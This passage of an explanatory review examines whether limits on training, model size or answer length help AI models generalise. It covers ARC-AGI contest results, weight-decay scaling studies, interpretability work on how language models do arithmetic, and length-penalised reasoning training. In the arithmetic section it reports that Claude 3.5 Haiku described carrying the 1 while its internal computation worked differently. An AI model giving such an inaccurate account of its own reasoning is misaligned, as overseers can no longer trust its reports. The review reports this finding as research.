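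In the same study, the time limit initially hurt a smaller model's performance. ARC Prize had measured Qwen3.8-27B, which has 27 billion parameters, at 42.4% when it could reason at length without a deadline, and at 22.8% on its low-effort setting. Under contest conditions, Nguyen and Trinh first got 26.81%, then raised this to 44.03%, mainly by managing time better. They gave every puzzle one long attempt before giving any puzzle a second, and they had the model write a program after each answer and check it against the examples. When the model ran out of time and had to answer anyway, it was rarely right.

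Extra training data didn't always help either. Nguyen and Trinh generated 95,993 puzzles from 12,000 distinct rules, and screened them so that none of twelve simple shortcuts, such as copying an example output, could solve any of them. Adding these puzzles to NVARC's training gave no improvement over 1,920 real ones.

The table compares systems on ARC-AGI-2. The scores come from different sets of puzzles, so small differences mean little.

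| System | Parameters | Earlier training | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| CompressARC | 76,000 | none | 4% |
| TRM | 7 million | ARC and similar puzzles | 7.8% |
| AlexNot | no network | none | 13.33% |
| From-scratch entry in the 2026 contest | 76 million | no pretrained model | 35.69% |
| NVARC | about 4 billion | language model, then synthetic puzzles | 24.03% |
| Nguyen and Trinh's best entry | 125 billion before pruning | large language model | 56.67% |
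| Frieder's entry | 176 billion before pruning | large language model | 87.22% |

The first four rows cover limits on training, and the last three cover limits on running a model already trained at scale. The 76-million-parameter entry, which Faisal mentions, is the most encouraging result for small models. It beat NVARC's 28.96% on the same leaderboard with about a fiftieth of the parameters and without starting from a pretrained language model. But it was more than 50 points behind Frieder's entry and had a thousand times as many parameters as CompressARC.

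### Frontier models and the number of moves

Commercial models can run without the contest's limits, and spending more on them has raised their scores. In late 2025, Google's Gemini 3 Pro scored 31% on ARC-AGI-2 at $0.81 per puzzle. The company Poetiq wrapped it in a program that repeatedly checks and revises its answers, which raised the score to 54% and the cost to $31 per puzzle. A year later, contest entries using about $0.42 of computing per puzzle scored far higher than both.

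Some of this progress may come from familiarity with the format. When Chollet and colleagues tested Gemini 3 Deep Think, a version that reasons for longer, their prompt contained only grids of numbers and didn't mention ARC or colours. The model's reasoning still referred to 3 as green and 6 as magenta, as in ARC's colour code. They conclude that its training data included a good deal of ARC material. They can't tell how much this helped, but they argue that a model can overfit to a whole style of puzzle without having seen the private puzzles. Familiarity with the format may also have helped contest entries built on pretrained models.

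ARC-AGI-3 makes that kind of preparation harder, and it also measures how many actions a player takes compared with people who tried the same games. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* (September 2026) reports that the model needed fewer actions than the median person on 96% of levels. It did this by summarizing each unfamiliar game as a compact set of logical rules in its own shorthand. This is close to what supporters of constrained training hope a limited learner will do, but the model came from one of the largest training efforts in the world. The benchmark measured how much experience the model needed in a new game, and nobody had limited what it learned beforehand.

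Limits on memory during the game lowered scores sharply. In ARC Prize's standard setup, where a model carries forward only the notes it saves, GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% for about $26,000. In a setup that preserved its reasoning between moves, it scored 99.9% for about $19,000. In July, OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) had reported a similar effect for GPT-5.6 Sol. By December, according to Faisal, GPT-6.2 Astra had reached 100% with its reasoning preserved and 70.3% without. Claude Fable 5.2 had the highest score in the standard setup, at 81.2%.

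The contest version of ARC-AGI-3 again limits how a system runs, giving each entry nine hours on a single GPU. Tufa Labs won with a score of 72.56%. An earlier Tufa Labs entry, which won a mid-year prize from ARC Prize, was a small open language model that plays by writing and running Python code.

Spending more computation on each move could lower the total cost. On its medium reasoning setting, GPT-6 Astra scored 38.6% in the standard setup and cost about $48,000. On the maximum setting, it scored 62.7% for a little over half as much, because it finished games in fewer actions, which required fewer model calls.

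## Constraints in language-model pretraining

The strongest ARC entries of 2026 started from language models, which acquire most of their abilities in pretraining. During pretraining, a model learns to predict the next token (a word or part of a word) in a large body of text. Developers usually apply only light weight decay and train the model solely to predict well, whether or not its method is general.

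### Arithmetic inside language models

In *Arithmetic Without Algorithms*, Nikankin, Reusch and colleagues (2024) studied how four language models trained this way solve short arithmetic problems such as "226 − 68 =". To find the units responsible for an answer, they replaced one unit's activity with its activity on a different problem and measured how much the probabilities of the two answers changed. In the later half of Llama3-8B, about 200 units per layer (1.5%) were enough to reproduce most of the model's arithmetic.

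Most of these units followed simple rules. One became active when the answer to a subtraction was between 150 and 180, and it raised the scores of numbers in that range. Others responded to even numbers or to problems with two identical numbers. No single unit could solve 226 − 68, but many gave 158 a small boost, and together they gave it the highest score. Nikankin and colleagues matched 91% of the important units to rules like these and called the collection a "bag of heuristics".

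Switching off all the units for one rule lowered accuracy on the problems that rule covered by 29 percentage points on average, from about 95%. Accuracy didn't fall further partly because other rules still favoured the right answer. More rules applied to the problems the model got wrong than to those it got right, but together they favoured the correct answer slightly less strongly, so the mistakes didn't come from having too few rules.

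Lack of space for a table of answers can't be the whole reason the model used heuristics. There are about 500,000 sums of two whole numbers with a total below 1,000, and storing their answers takes about 5 million bits. At the 3.6 bits per parameter that Morris and colleagues measured, the table would fill about 1.4 million parameters, less than 0.02% of Llama3-8B. But the parameters also have to store what the model learns from the rest of the training text. Most of these sums probably appear in that text seldom or never, so a rule that helps with thousands of them reduces the loss more than a single stored answer does.

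Nikankin and colleagues examined saved copies of Pythia-6.9B from step 23,000, the earliest that was good at arithmetic, to step 143,000. Heuristics were the main source of correct answers throughout, and the final set built up gradually. Unlike memorised answers in grokking, they weren't replaced by a better method later in training.

In *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition*, Kantamneni and Tegmark (2025) interpreted two of the same models differently. They found that Pythia-6.9B, GPT-J and Llama3.1-8B represent a number by its position along a line and on several circles, which have 2, 5, 10 and 100 steps. A model can then add by rotating around these circles, much as small networks do in modular addition. For 36 + 59, it starts at 0 on the ten-step circle, moves 6 steps and then 9 more, and stops at 5, the last digit of 95.

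"Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition" proposes that models represent a number by its positions on a line and several circles, and add by turning around the circles. To test this, the researchers rebuilt a number's internal representation from those positions alone. Inserting this simplified version into GPT-J had most of the effect of inserting the original. However, they couldn't isolate the step that combines two positions into the position of the sum, and they acknowledge that turning may be only one of several methods the models use.

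Some of the disagreement is about how to describe the same units. A unit that responds when the answer is a multiple of 5 is a heuristic in one account and part of a five-step circle in the other. Researchers still dispute whether a coherent procedure connects such units, and *Disentangling Mathematical Reasoning in LLMs* (2026) describes the question as open.

Anthropic's researchers reported on their site, the Transformer Circuits Thread, that a later model, Claude 3.5 Haiku, used a mixture of methods for addition. To add 36 and 59, the model estimated the total as roughly 92 and separately looked up the last digit of 6 + 9. Combining "near 92" with "ends in 5" gave 95. When the researchers asked how it had got the answer, the model described carrying the 1, as taught in school, although its internal activity showed a different process.

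The model also used the same lookup outside ordinary sums. In an academic citation, the lookup helped the model predict the publication year of volume 36 of a journal by adding 36 to 1959, the year before the journal's first volume. Replacing the lookup for 6 + 9 with the one for 9 + 9 changed the predicted year from 1995 to 1998. So a narrow rule can be useful in many different contexts.

Naganna, Sijan and Kalita (2026), in *Are Arithmetic Heuristic Neurons Form-Invariant?*, found similar reuse in three Llama-3 models. A small set of units handled the same calculation whether it was written in symbols, in Python code or as a word problem. When a model solved a calculation in one format but not in another, copying these units' activity from the successful run into the failed one corrected more than 97% of addition and subtraction failures. However, the copied activity probably contained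 the answer, so the repair doesn't explain what went wrong.

A model that uses a rule in many contexts may still fail to apply it to longer numbers. *Rethinking Evaluation for Principled Generalization Using a Kripkean Challenge* (2026) reports on a small Llama model after further training on arithmetic. The last digits of the two numbers were easy to read from the model's internal activity, but the last digit of their sum was almost absent. Even when the model's internal representation of numbers improved, its accuracy collapsed on additions with more digits. This is the most direct evidence here that the model had not learned a general strategy for addition.

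The way a model receives numbers also affects what it learns. *Convergent Evolution* (2026) reports that in models trained on addition from scratch, how numbers are split into tokens determines whether circular representations emerge. When each number is a single token, several strategies work, and which representation appears depends on the optimiser. *Modular Arithmetic* (2025) found separate circuits for separate digit positions. None of these results required changing the model's size or the weight penalty.

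Most of these experiments tested models much weaker than the leading ones of late 2026 and required them to answer in a single step. The results show what those models had learned in pretraining, but they don't establish a limit on what a model can calculate when it writes out its working.

### Limited text and plentiful compute

Each year, the supply of web text grows by about 3%, while the compute developers use for pretraining grows about fourfold. In *Pre-training under infinite compute*, Kim, Kotha and colleagues (2025) therefore asked how best to train on a fixed amount of text with unlimited compute. They trained models with 150 million to 1.4 billion parameters on only 200 million tokens, making several passes over the text.

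With the standard weight decay of 0.1, the extra compute soon stopped helping. Too many passes through the text made predictions on new text worse, and the 1.4-billion-parameter model did worse than the 600-million-parameter one. The team then tuned weight decay, the learning rate and the number of passes together for each size. The best weight decay was 0.8 for the smallest model and 3.2, about 30 times the standard value, for the two largest. With these settings, the loss kept falling as the models grew.

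They also trained ensembles, groups of models that differ only in their random starting weights and the order of their training text. An ensemble combines its members' scores for each possible next token. Large ensembles worked best when each member was trained with about half the weight decay and twice as many passes over the text as a model used alone. These settings made each member overfit more but improved the combined predictions.

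The table gives the loss on new text. The projected values come from fitting a curve to the measured losses and extending it.

| Method | Loss | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Best model with standard weight decay | 3.75 | measured |
| One model of 300 million parameters, tuned | 3.57 | measured |
| One tuned model, unlimited size | 3.43 | projected |
| Eight models of 300 million parameters each | 3.32 | measured |
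| Unlimited number of models, each of unlimited size | 3.17 | projected |

A loss of 3.75 means that the model gives the correct token a probability of about 2.4% on average (a geometric mean), while 3.17 corresponds to about 4.2%. Kim and colleagues estimate that the standard method would need 5.17 times as much text to reach the lowest projected loss. Their best ensemble also beat the best model with standard weight decay by about 9% on average across three simple question-answering tests.

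The pressure toward small weights complemented large compute rather than replacing it. A common rule for compute-efficient training is 20 tokens per parameter, which for this much text would mean a model of only 10 million parameters. The largest tuned model was 140 times that size and was trained on the text eight times, so its training took over a thousand times as much arithmetic. Strong weight decay made the extra arithmetic worthwhile. This is close to what Wilson recommends, a large model with a soft preference for simplicity, and it doesn't support shrinking the model.

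Earlier theoretical work by Allen-Zhu and Li gives one explanation for why ensembles succeed. If several features of the data are each good enough for most predictions, a single model tends to learn only some of them. Models with different starting points learn different ones, so an ensemble can use more of them. Ensembling probably wouldn't help with Shah's collages of digits and vehicles, because every network learned the digit.

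Strong weight decay doesn't always help when data is limited. When Kim and colleagues trained the already pretrained Llama 3.2 3B further on mathematical text, weight decay didn't help, but ensembling still did. An ensemble of eight models trained on 4 billion tokens averaged 40.6% on three mathematics tests, compared with 39.2% for a single model trained on 73 billion.

### The price of strong weight decay

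Lovelace, Belardi and colleagues (2026), in *Prescriptive Scaling Laws for Data Constrained Training*, measured when strong weight decay is worth its cost. They trained hundreds of models with up to a billion parameters and fitted formulas that predict the loss. The simplest one is:

loss = E + A/N^α + B/D^β + P × R × N/U

N is the number of parameters, U is the number of unique tokens in the training text, and R is the number of times the model rereads the text after the first pass. D is the total number of tokens it reads, including repeats. The other letters are constants that the researchers fitted to their results. E is the error from the part of language that no model can predict. The next two terms are the added error from a model that is too small and from too little training.

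The last term is the penalty for overfitting, which grows with each repeat and grows faster when the model is large relative to the text. Raising weight decay from 0.1 to 1.0 cut the coefficient P by about 70%. By this formula, a model could be trained on the same text about three times as often with the same overfitting penalty. A more detailed version of the formula fits the results better, and in it each repeat adds a larger penalty than the last, so the true gain is probably smaller.

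In single-pass training, however, strong weight decay gave a higher loss at every compute budget. This makes sense because the model sees each token only once, so there is little overfitting for the penalty to prevent, but the penalty still makes real patterns harder to fit.

Lovelace and colleagues predicted that strong weight decay would become the better choice at about 3.2 × 10^18 arithmetic operations with 250 million unique tokens, and near 10^19 with 500 million. They then trained new models at the sizes and numbers of passes that their detailed formula recommended. The table gives the models' perplexity, which is e raised to the power of the loss. A perplexity of 20 means that a model is as uncertain as if it were choosing among 20 equally likely tokens.

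| Different tokens | Training operations | Perplexity, weight decay 0.1 | Perplexity, weight decay 1.0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 250 million | 3 × 10^18 | 23.38 | 22.93 |
| 250 million | 5 × 10^18 | 22.91 | 21.66 |
| 250 million | 1 × 10^19 | 23.13 | 20.34 |
| 500 million | 1 × 10^19 | 18.52 | 18.75 |
| 500 million | 3 × 10^19 | 18.16 | 16.63 |

With 250 million tokens, more than tripling the compute hardly improved predictions under standard weight decay but lowered perplexity by 2.6 under strong weight decay. At the largest compute budget for that amount of text, the formula gave 3 billion parameters and two passes through the text for standard weight decay, and 1 billion parameters and six passes for strong weight decay. The smaller model predicted better with the same compute, though it was still far larger than the rule of 20 tokens per parameter gives.

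Lovelace and colleagues also tried weight decays of 0.5 and 3.0. Higher values always reduced overfitting but raised the loss in single-pass training, so the best value depended on the compute budget and the amount of text. They caution that their formula may not hold for the largest commercial models. A developer with plenty of new text would have little reason to use high weight decay, although many developers already repeat their best text or have only small collections in specialised fields.

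### Masked words and small starting weights

Weight decay can also explain why diffusion language models, which learn to fill in randomly hidden tokens instead of reading from left to right, had outperformed ordinary models on limited text. Xu, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Data-Constrained Language Model Pretraining*, reproduced that advantage at 257 million parameters with standard weight decay, where the diffusion model's loss was 3.60 and the ordinary model's was 3.88. After they tuned the ordinary model and used the same strong weight decay for both, the diffusion model's loss was 3.48 and the ordinary model's was 3.42. The diffusion model's figure is an upper bound, so this small difference doesn't show which model is better.

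The team then tested whether hiding tokens could still help an ordinary model that already had strong weight decay. At each step, the model predicted the next token twice, once from the normal text and once from a copy with random tokens hidden. Training minimised the loss on the normal text plus a multiple of the loss on the copy. The idea is that a model can't rely on the exact wording of a passage it has seen before if some of the words are missing.

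This lowered the loss in every matched pair of runs on 100 million unique tokens, at every model size. The reduction grew from 0.006 at 72 million parameters to about 0.03 at 1.4 billion, where the loss fell from 3.347 to 3.317. Xu and colleagues estimate that, for training sets of 200 to 400 million tokens, it helped as much as having about 1.3 times as much text. It also needed more compute, since the model processed every passage twice.

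The largest gains came where the preceding text was unusual, such as after a rare name or a mixture of scripts. That fits the idea that masking discourages reliance on exact wording. But while masking reduced the loss by at least one unit on 6.61% of tokens, it increased the loss by at least that much on 5.41%. The most striking test result, a rise from 45.1% to 55.3% on a set of yes-or-no questions, is weak evidence because guessing would give about 50%.

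In *Scalable Complexity Control Facilitates Reasoning Ability of LLMs*, Hang, Yao and colleagues (2025) combined strong weight decay with smaller starting weights. They drew the starting weights at random with a standard deviation of d^(−γ), where d is the number of inputs to a layer. With 1,024 inputs, the usual γ of 0.5 gives a standard deviation of about 0.03, while a γ of 1 gives about 0.001. The idea is that units with very small starting weights tend to form groups whose members do similar things, so the network behaves as if it had fewer units.

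Two models with 0.9 billion parameters were trained on 600 billion tokens, one with ordinary settings and the other with smaller initial weights (γ = 1) and ten times the weight decay. The second scored 40.2% on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics word problems, compared with 21.8% for the first. At 2.4 billion parameters and a trillion tokens, slightly smaller initial weights than usual (γ = 0.58) and the same increase in weight decay raised the GSM8K score from 52.8% to 63.8%. Average scores across 15 tests rose by 4.6 points at the smaller size and 3.4 points at the larger.

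The gains varied by type of reasoning. On MATH, a harder set of problems, the larger model improved by only one point, and on MMLU-Pro, a difficult test of knowledge and reasoning across many subjects, it lost half a point. The team also reports that very small starting weights made training unstable in larger models, so they chose the milder setting.

The main comparison changed both weight decay and the size of the starting weights, so it can't show how much each contributed. Lovelace and colleagues found that strong weight decay alone raised the loss when the text was new. The smaller starting weights may explain the difference between the two results, or the effect may depend on model size and training length. Test scores can also improve for reasons that the average loss on web text doesn't capture.

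### Better predictions without a better method

Kim, Lovelace, Xu and their colleagues mainly measured loss. Hang and colleagues relied mostly on test scores, but they also looked inside their models and found that smaller starting weights made the representations of common tokens more alike and concentrated the attention layers on fewer patterns. These are signs of a simpler network, but they don't show how it solves a problem.

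Average loss is also too broad a measure to reveal most changes of strategy. Suppose one token in 10,000 is the answer to a sum, and a model replaces its heuristics with a perfect algorithm, cutting its loss on those tokens from 3 to 0. Its average loss would fall by only 0.0003, a hundredth of the gain that Xu and colleagues got from masking. A large fall in average loss could also come from better guesses about names and punctuation.

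An ensemble can likewise improve predictions without any of its members learning a more general strategy. If eight models each have a bag of heuristics, combining their scores can cancel some of their separate errors, but the ensemble is still a bag of heuristics, with a longer description length than any of its members.

Circuit efficiency isn't enough to predict how stronger weight decay would change a language model's arithmetic, because a set of heuristics could be the most efficient circuit for the short sums found in ordinary text. Nikankin and colleagues were unsure whether regularisation would help. A direct test would be to train two language models that differ only in weight decay, trace how each adds, and then have both add longer numbers.

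### Pruning, distillation and quantisation

Developers can also constrain a model by shrinking it after training. Pruning removes weights, quantisation stores each weight with fewer bits, and distillation trains a new, usually smaller model to imitate an existing one.

Pruning sometimes makes a network more accurate on new data, and the traditional explanation is that a smaller network has less room to overfit. Jin, Carbin and colleagues tested this explanation on image classifiers in *Pruning's Effect on Generalization Through the Lens of Training and Regularization* (2022). The pruning method they studied trains a network, removes the smallest weights, trains the rest again, and repeats the cycle many times. They compared it with a version that used the same training cycles but removed no weights.

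For one common network on CIFAR-10, the two versions had indistinguishable test errors as long as pruning left more than 1% of the weights. In that range, the benefit came from the extra training, not the smaller size. Better performance after pruning is therefore poor evidence, by itself, that limited capacity led to a more general strategy.

Removing weights did help when some of the labels were wrong. Pruned networks fitted the wrong labels less closely, and their advantage over the original networks grew with the share of wrong labels. Making a network narrower had a similar effect. The constraint helped because it left less capacity for memorizing the wrong labels.

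But some exceptions are worth learning. Jin and colleagues found that pruning most affected the training examples with the most influence on what a network learns. A small fraction of these examples had wrong or ambiguous labels, but most helped the network generalise. An unusual but correct example can look much like a mislabelled one, so heavy pruning could also make a network worse on some rare cases it should get right. Average accuracy could easily hide this decline. If rare cases made up one in 200 test questions, getting them all wrong instead of right would lower accuracy by only half a percentage point.

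Distillation preserved most of the ensemble's improvement in loss in Kim and colleagues' experiments. They trained a single model of 300 million parameters on a mixture of the original text and new text generated by the ensemble of eight models. This student reached a loss of 3.36, keeping 83% of the ensemble's advantage over the best ordinary model of the student's size, with an eighth of the ensemble's parameters. Since the student was no smaller than that ordinary model, a tighter limit on size can't explain its lower loss. Even a student trained on the original text and text from a single model of its own size outperformed its teacher.

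The average loss doesn't show whether the missing 17% was spread evenly or came mostly from rare words and facts. A model mainly generates text to which it assigns high probability, so a student model trained only on that text could miss many rare words and facts. Keeping the original text in the mixture probably reduced that risk.

Quantisation directly limits how many bits a model can store. A model that had memorised 3.6 bits per parameter would lose at least a sixth of that information if it were stored at three bits per parameter. Frieder's compressed contest entry still did well on ARC-AGI-2, but those puzzles require few memorised facts, so its score is weak evidence of how much rare knowledge the model lost.

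## Reasoning models penalised for long answers

Pruning and quantisation make a model smaller, but developers can also limit how much it computes for each answer. A reasoning model writes out its working before answering, so longer working takes more inference compute. Penalising length is therefore a practical way to penalise computing time, as Achille and Soatto recommend on theoretical grounds.

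Reasoning models learn to write long chains of reasoning mainly through reinforcement learning. For each training question, the model writes several answers, and a checker marks each one right or wrong. Training then makes answers that scored above the group's average more likely and the others less likely.

This reward doesn't depend on length, yet answers tend to grow. Setlur, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *e3*, attribute this to models often being better at checking an answer than at finding one. If each attempt at a problem succeeds 20% of the time and the model always recognises a failure, making up to ten attempts raises its chance of success to 89%, so training favours answers that keep trying. In their experiments, a small Llama model's working grew clearly longer on a number puzzle where it could check its attempts, but not on multiplication, where it was poor at checking. After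 they taught it to check its multiplications, its working on those grew too.

### A price per token

Peng, Ouyang and colleagues (2026), in *Think Dense, Not Long*, start from a simple length penalty, where γ is the price per token:

reward = 1 − γ × length for a correct answer, and 0 for a wrong one

The table applies it to a group of three answers, with γ set to 0.0001. Their average reward is 0.43.

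| Answer | Tokens | Reward | Compared with the average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short and correct | 1,000 | 0.9 | +0.47 |
| Long and correct | 6,000 | 0.4 | −0.03 |
| Short and wrong | 200 | 0 | −0.43 |

The long answer is correct but scores slightly below average, so training makes it less likely. With this length penalty, a correct answer of more than 10,000 tokens would score lower than a wrong one.

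### The best length for accuracy

In a controlled study, *On the Optimal Reasoning Length for RL-Trained Language Models*, Nohara, Nakamura and Yokota (2026) trained three models of 1.5 to 4 billion parameters with length penalties of different types and strengths. In most cases, accuracy rose with average output length up to a point, then levelled off or fell. They found this pattern on four mathematics benchmarks and, for the one model they trained on code, two coding benchmarks.

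The clearest case was a 4-billion-parameter model on AIME 2024, a hard mathematics contest for American high-school students. The best penalised version scored 24.7% with about 6,600 tokens per answer, while the version without a penalty scored 19.5% with more than 12,000. For another model, the version without a penalty matched or slightly beat the best penalised version.

Nohara and colleagues also put each question to the models many times and recorded the most common answer. That answer was right on more questions as length increased, even where the accuracy of single answers fell. For example, suppose a model with short working always gets the same 7 out of 10 questions right. With long working, it gets each of 8 questions right on 80% of attempts and never solves the other 2. Its accuracy on single answers falls from 70% to 64%, but the accuracy of its most common answer rises from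 70% to 80%.

Individual answers became less consistent at long lengths, so the decline in accuracy there doesn't mean that longer working led to worse methods. A vote among several answers could correct for the inconsistency, but would require more computing. A length penalty can raise accuracy just by making a model more consistent.

### Cutting answers by 70%

Liu, Dong and colleagues (2025), in *DLER*, used an even blunter penalty: any answer longer than 4,000 tokens received no reward. They trained two small models derived from DeepSeek-R1 on about 40,000 competition problems. Average answer length on five mathematics tests fell from 7,747 tokens to 2,405 for the 7-billion-parameter model and from 10,499 to 2,466 for the 1.5-billion-parameter one. Both models became more accurate on all five tests, although the larger one gained only 0.2 points on AIME 2024.

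Earlier efforts to train models with this kind of limit had lost accuracy, which Liu and colleagues blame on poor optimisation rather than on the limit. Early in training, for nearly half the questions, all 16 attempts scored zero, mainly because they ran over the limit. Training compares attempts at the same question, so the model learns nothing from a question when they all score the same. Cutting answers off also made the remaining scores noisier. A standard safeguard that caps how far one update can change a token's probability often blocked updates to words such as "Wait" and "Alternatively", which tend to begin a new line of reasoning.

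Liu and colleagues skipped questions on which every attempt scored the same, rescaled the scores across many questions, and loosened the cap. These changes recovered the accuracy that simpler training had lost. However, the main comparison is with the models before this training, so some of the gain may come from extra practice on competition problems. Even with the improved method, switching to a different length penalty only traded accuracy against length.

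A stronger 8-billion-parameter model's accuracy on AIME 2024 also fell, from 66.4% to 63.5% with a limit of 6,000 tokens. Liu and colleagues blame the quality of the public training data. They recovered the lost accuracy by taking only the largest weight changes from training, scaling them down, and adding them to the original model's weights. The merged model's answers were still 46% shorter than the original's.

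### Where simple penalties fail

Peng and colleagues got worse results with the simple per-token penalty. They trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model on 2,470 competition problems and tested it on four sets. The table lists the sets from easiest to hardest and gives accuracy, with the average token count in brackets. The last column shows results for their own method, which lowers the penalty on questions the model rarely gets right.

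| Test | No length penalty | Fixed price | Adjusted price |
|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 85.1% (1,921) | 76.1% (421) | 85.0% (1,211) |
| MATH500 | 86.1% (4,166) | 84.3% (3,069) | 86.2% (3,248) |
| AMC 2023 | 76.1% (6,953) | 74.5% (5,336) | 76.3% (5,556) |
| AIME 2025 | 25.0% (11,202) | 23.3% (10,160) | 26.5% (9,616) |

Part of their explanation is that wrong answers lower the group's average, so training pushes correct answers to be too short. But a lower average helps every correct answer. Without the wrong answer in the earlier example, the average would be 0.65, and the long correct answer would be 0.25 below it instead of 0.03.

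They also argue that a fixed length penalty is too large for hard questions, which need long working, and too small to remove waste from easy ones. Their results don't fit this well. The fixed penalty shortened answers by 78% on GSM8K, the easiest test, but by only 9% on AIME, and accuracy also fell most on GSM8K. A likely reason is that when every attempt at a question is correct, the scores differ only because of length. GRPO, the standard training method, then rescales the scores within that group of attempts, so even a small difference has a large effect.

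He, Zhou and colleagues (2026) question the idea that harder problems always need more tokens in *To Think or Not to Think*. In their tests, length mattered mainly on questions that a model got right between a quarter and three quarters of the time. It made little difference on easier or harder questions.

He and colleagues also tried penalising length in both correct and wrong answers. Under this penalty, a correct answer that uses the full token allowance scores zero, almost the same as a very short wrong one. A 4-billion-parameter model's answers got shorter at first but grew again later in training, mainly because wrong answers got longer. They suspect that the continued pressure damaged the model's ability to finish a valid solution. Rewarding length instead made answers longer, but the extra text was increasingly repetitive late in training.

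*Implicit Compression Regularization* (2026) reports that stronger penalties also lose more accuracy for the same reduction in length. None of this refutes Liu and colleagues, because the groups led by Peng and He used standard GRPO for their simple penalties, without the full set of changes that Liu and colleagues recommend.

### Less repetition or a different method

Most of these papers measure length and accuracy but don't establish whether a penalty changes how a model solves problems or only removes repetition. Liu and colleagues give some evidence by counting the steps in their larger model's working on AIME 2024. The average fell from 461 steps to 118, while the number of tokens per step fell only from 34 to 29. The number of words that signal a change of direction, such as "Wait" and "But", fell by about the same proportion as the number of steps.

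This looks more like a shortened version of the same method than a new one, especially since the largest cut was in wrong answers, from 736 steps to 131. But correct answers also lost more than half their steps, and we can't tell from a step count whether the checks removed were redundant or useful.

Whether a length penalty works may depend on whether the model already has a shorter method. *How Reinforcement Learning After Next-Token Prediction Facilitates Learning* (2025) reports on reinforcement learning with a length penalty, started from different pretraining checkpoints of a model. Training from a late checkpoint produced a fast and accurate model, but training failed from an earlier checkpoint that hadn't yet learned to produce correct answers of medium length.

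*Beyond What Seems Necessary* (Xue, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested more directly how a token limit affects a model's method. They trained versions of a 1.5-billion-parameter model to solve polynomial equations, with limits from 128 to 4,096 tokens, and also tested them on mixed arithmetic. Accuracy on new polynomial problems peaked at a limit of 256 tokens and then fell slightly, while accuracy on arithmetic kept rising as the training limit increased. The pattern was the same when every model could use 4,096 tokens in the test, so the training limit caused it.

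With limits of 128 or 256 tokens, the models earned almost no reward for a long time. Then their answers suddenly became much shorter, the reward began to rise, and they ended up answering with little working. The tight limits apparently pushed them into a different, less general method, the opposite of what the argument for scarcity predicts. The evidence comes from one small model and one pair of topics, with three runs at each limit.

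Xue and colleagues found a similar pattern in looped transformers, which apply the same layers repeatedly, so extra loops add computing time but no parameters. The task was to follow a chain of four lookups through a string. Accuracy on problems like those in training was close to 100% with two loops, but accuracy on a different class of problems kept improving up to about 44 loops.

A small case of their theory shows how extra steps could help. Suppose the correct rule sends 0 to 1, 1 to 2 and 2 back to 0, but training covers only the first two. A model that can compute any function could send 2 anywhere. If the model must apply a single operation four times, only the correct rule fits. Sending 2 to 1, for example, would require four applications to swap 1 and 2, but an operation that swaps them also swaps them back on every second application, so four applications leave them where they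 started.

The requirement to reuse one operation is a constraint that increases computing time. Extra steps don't always help. With five repeats instead of four, the rule that sends 2 to 1 becomes possible again.

### Transfer after length-limited training

Few studies test length-limited models on problems outside their training, and fewer compare them with models that had the same training without a limit. For example, all five of Liu and colleagues' main tests are mathematical.

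Hammoud, Alhamoud and colleagues (2025), in *Train Long, Think Short*, tested changed problem statements. They trained a 7-billion-parameter model on GSM8K in two ways. One version had a target of 87 tokens throughout, while the other started at 256 and tightened gradually to 87. Both ended up writing answers of about the same length, but gradual tightening gave better results:

| Test | Fixed target | Gradual tightening |
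|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 82.7% | 86.2% |
| SVAMP (altered school problems) | 77.7% | 85.0% |
| GSM+ (altered to be misleading) | 62.8% | 67.6% |

The gap was wider on both sets of altered problems than on GSM8K itself, so the usual test understated the harm from starting with a tight length target. The comparison doesn't include the same training without a length target, so it can't show whether gradual tightening also did harm.

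In *Selective Latent Thinking* (2026), a length penalty shortened a 1-billion-parameter model's answers on GSM8K from 78 tokens to 29. Accuracy fell by about a third, from 53.9% to 35.6%. On GSM-Hard, which the model was not trained on, it fell by nearly half, from 15.3% to 8.1%. The original working was so brief that it probably contained little repetition to remove.

Zavidnyi, Kovrigin and colleagues (2026), in *Budget Internalization*, tested whether the effects of training on mathematics with a token limit transfer to other subjects. They trained Qwen3.5-4B, a 4-billion-parameter model, with limits of about 4,000 and 8,000 tokens. At 4,000 tokens, the original model never finished its AIME answers, and training with that limit raised accuracy by 34.8 percentage points. But the trained model did much worse than the original when both could use 64,000 tokens. The table shows the difference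 between each trained model and the original at 64,000 tokens, in percentage points.

| Test | 4,000-token training limit | 8,000-token training limit |
|---|---|---|
| AIME | −30.2 | −24.6 |
| GPQA-Diamond (graduate-level science) | −9.1 | −2.2 |
| LiveCodeBench (programming) | −9.0 | −1.0 |

The shorter answers carried over to science and programming, where they did less harm. With the 8,000-token limit, average length on the programming test fell from about 38,000 tokens to 8,000, and the score dropped by one point. Another model, Nemotron-3-Nano-4B, gained up to 4 points on GPQA. Zavidnyi and colleagues suggest that these tests require less extended reasoning than AIME.

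To check whether the trained model was just stopping too early, they removed its final answer, added the word "Wait" and made it continue, up to four times. This did not improve its AIME score, but raised its science and programming scores by 2.7 and 5 points. They conclude that training had compressed the reasoning itself. But the model wrote fewer than 3,000 extra tokens on average, while the original used about 27,000 on AIME, so the test can't rule out that much longer reasoning would have helped.

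The large loss on AIME conflicts with Liu and colleagues' results, even though both groups used the same training problems and a limit of about 4,000 tokens. Liu and colleagues' improved training method may explain the difference, since Zavidnyi and colleagues tried several changes to the training objective but not the full method. The starting models also differed. Qwen3.5-4B probably had more useful long reasoning to lose, since it scored about 79% on AIME when it had enough tokens, while Liu and colleagues' 7-billion-parameter model scored 55% with about half as many tokens per answer.

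Training on cut-off reasoning seems to do more harm than training on naturally short answers. Zavidnyi and colleagues trained Qwen to imitate two sets of its own correct answers, both with at most about 4,000 tokens of reasoning. In one set, the reasoning had ended naturally. In the other, they had cut longer reasoning off at the limit and made the model answer at once. With 64,000 tokens allowed, the model trained on naturally short answers beat the original by 4.3 points on AIME, while the one trained on cut-off answers fell 38.4 points below it. With 8,000 tokens allowed, however, training on cut-off answers raised accuracy by 9.3 points, while training on naturally short ones didn't improve it.

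Setlur and colleagues recommend setting a token limit that lets the model finish most of its answers, and raising it as the training problems get harder. They trained a 1.7-billion-parameter model this way, with a final limit of 16,000 tokens, and it kept improving when they allowed it 32,000.

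## Limited learners compared with people

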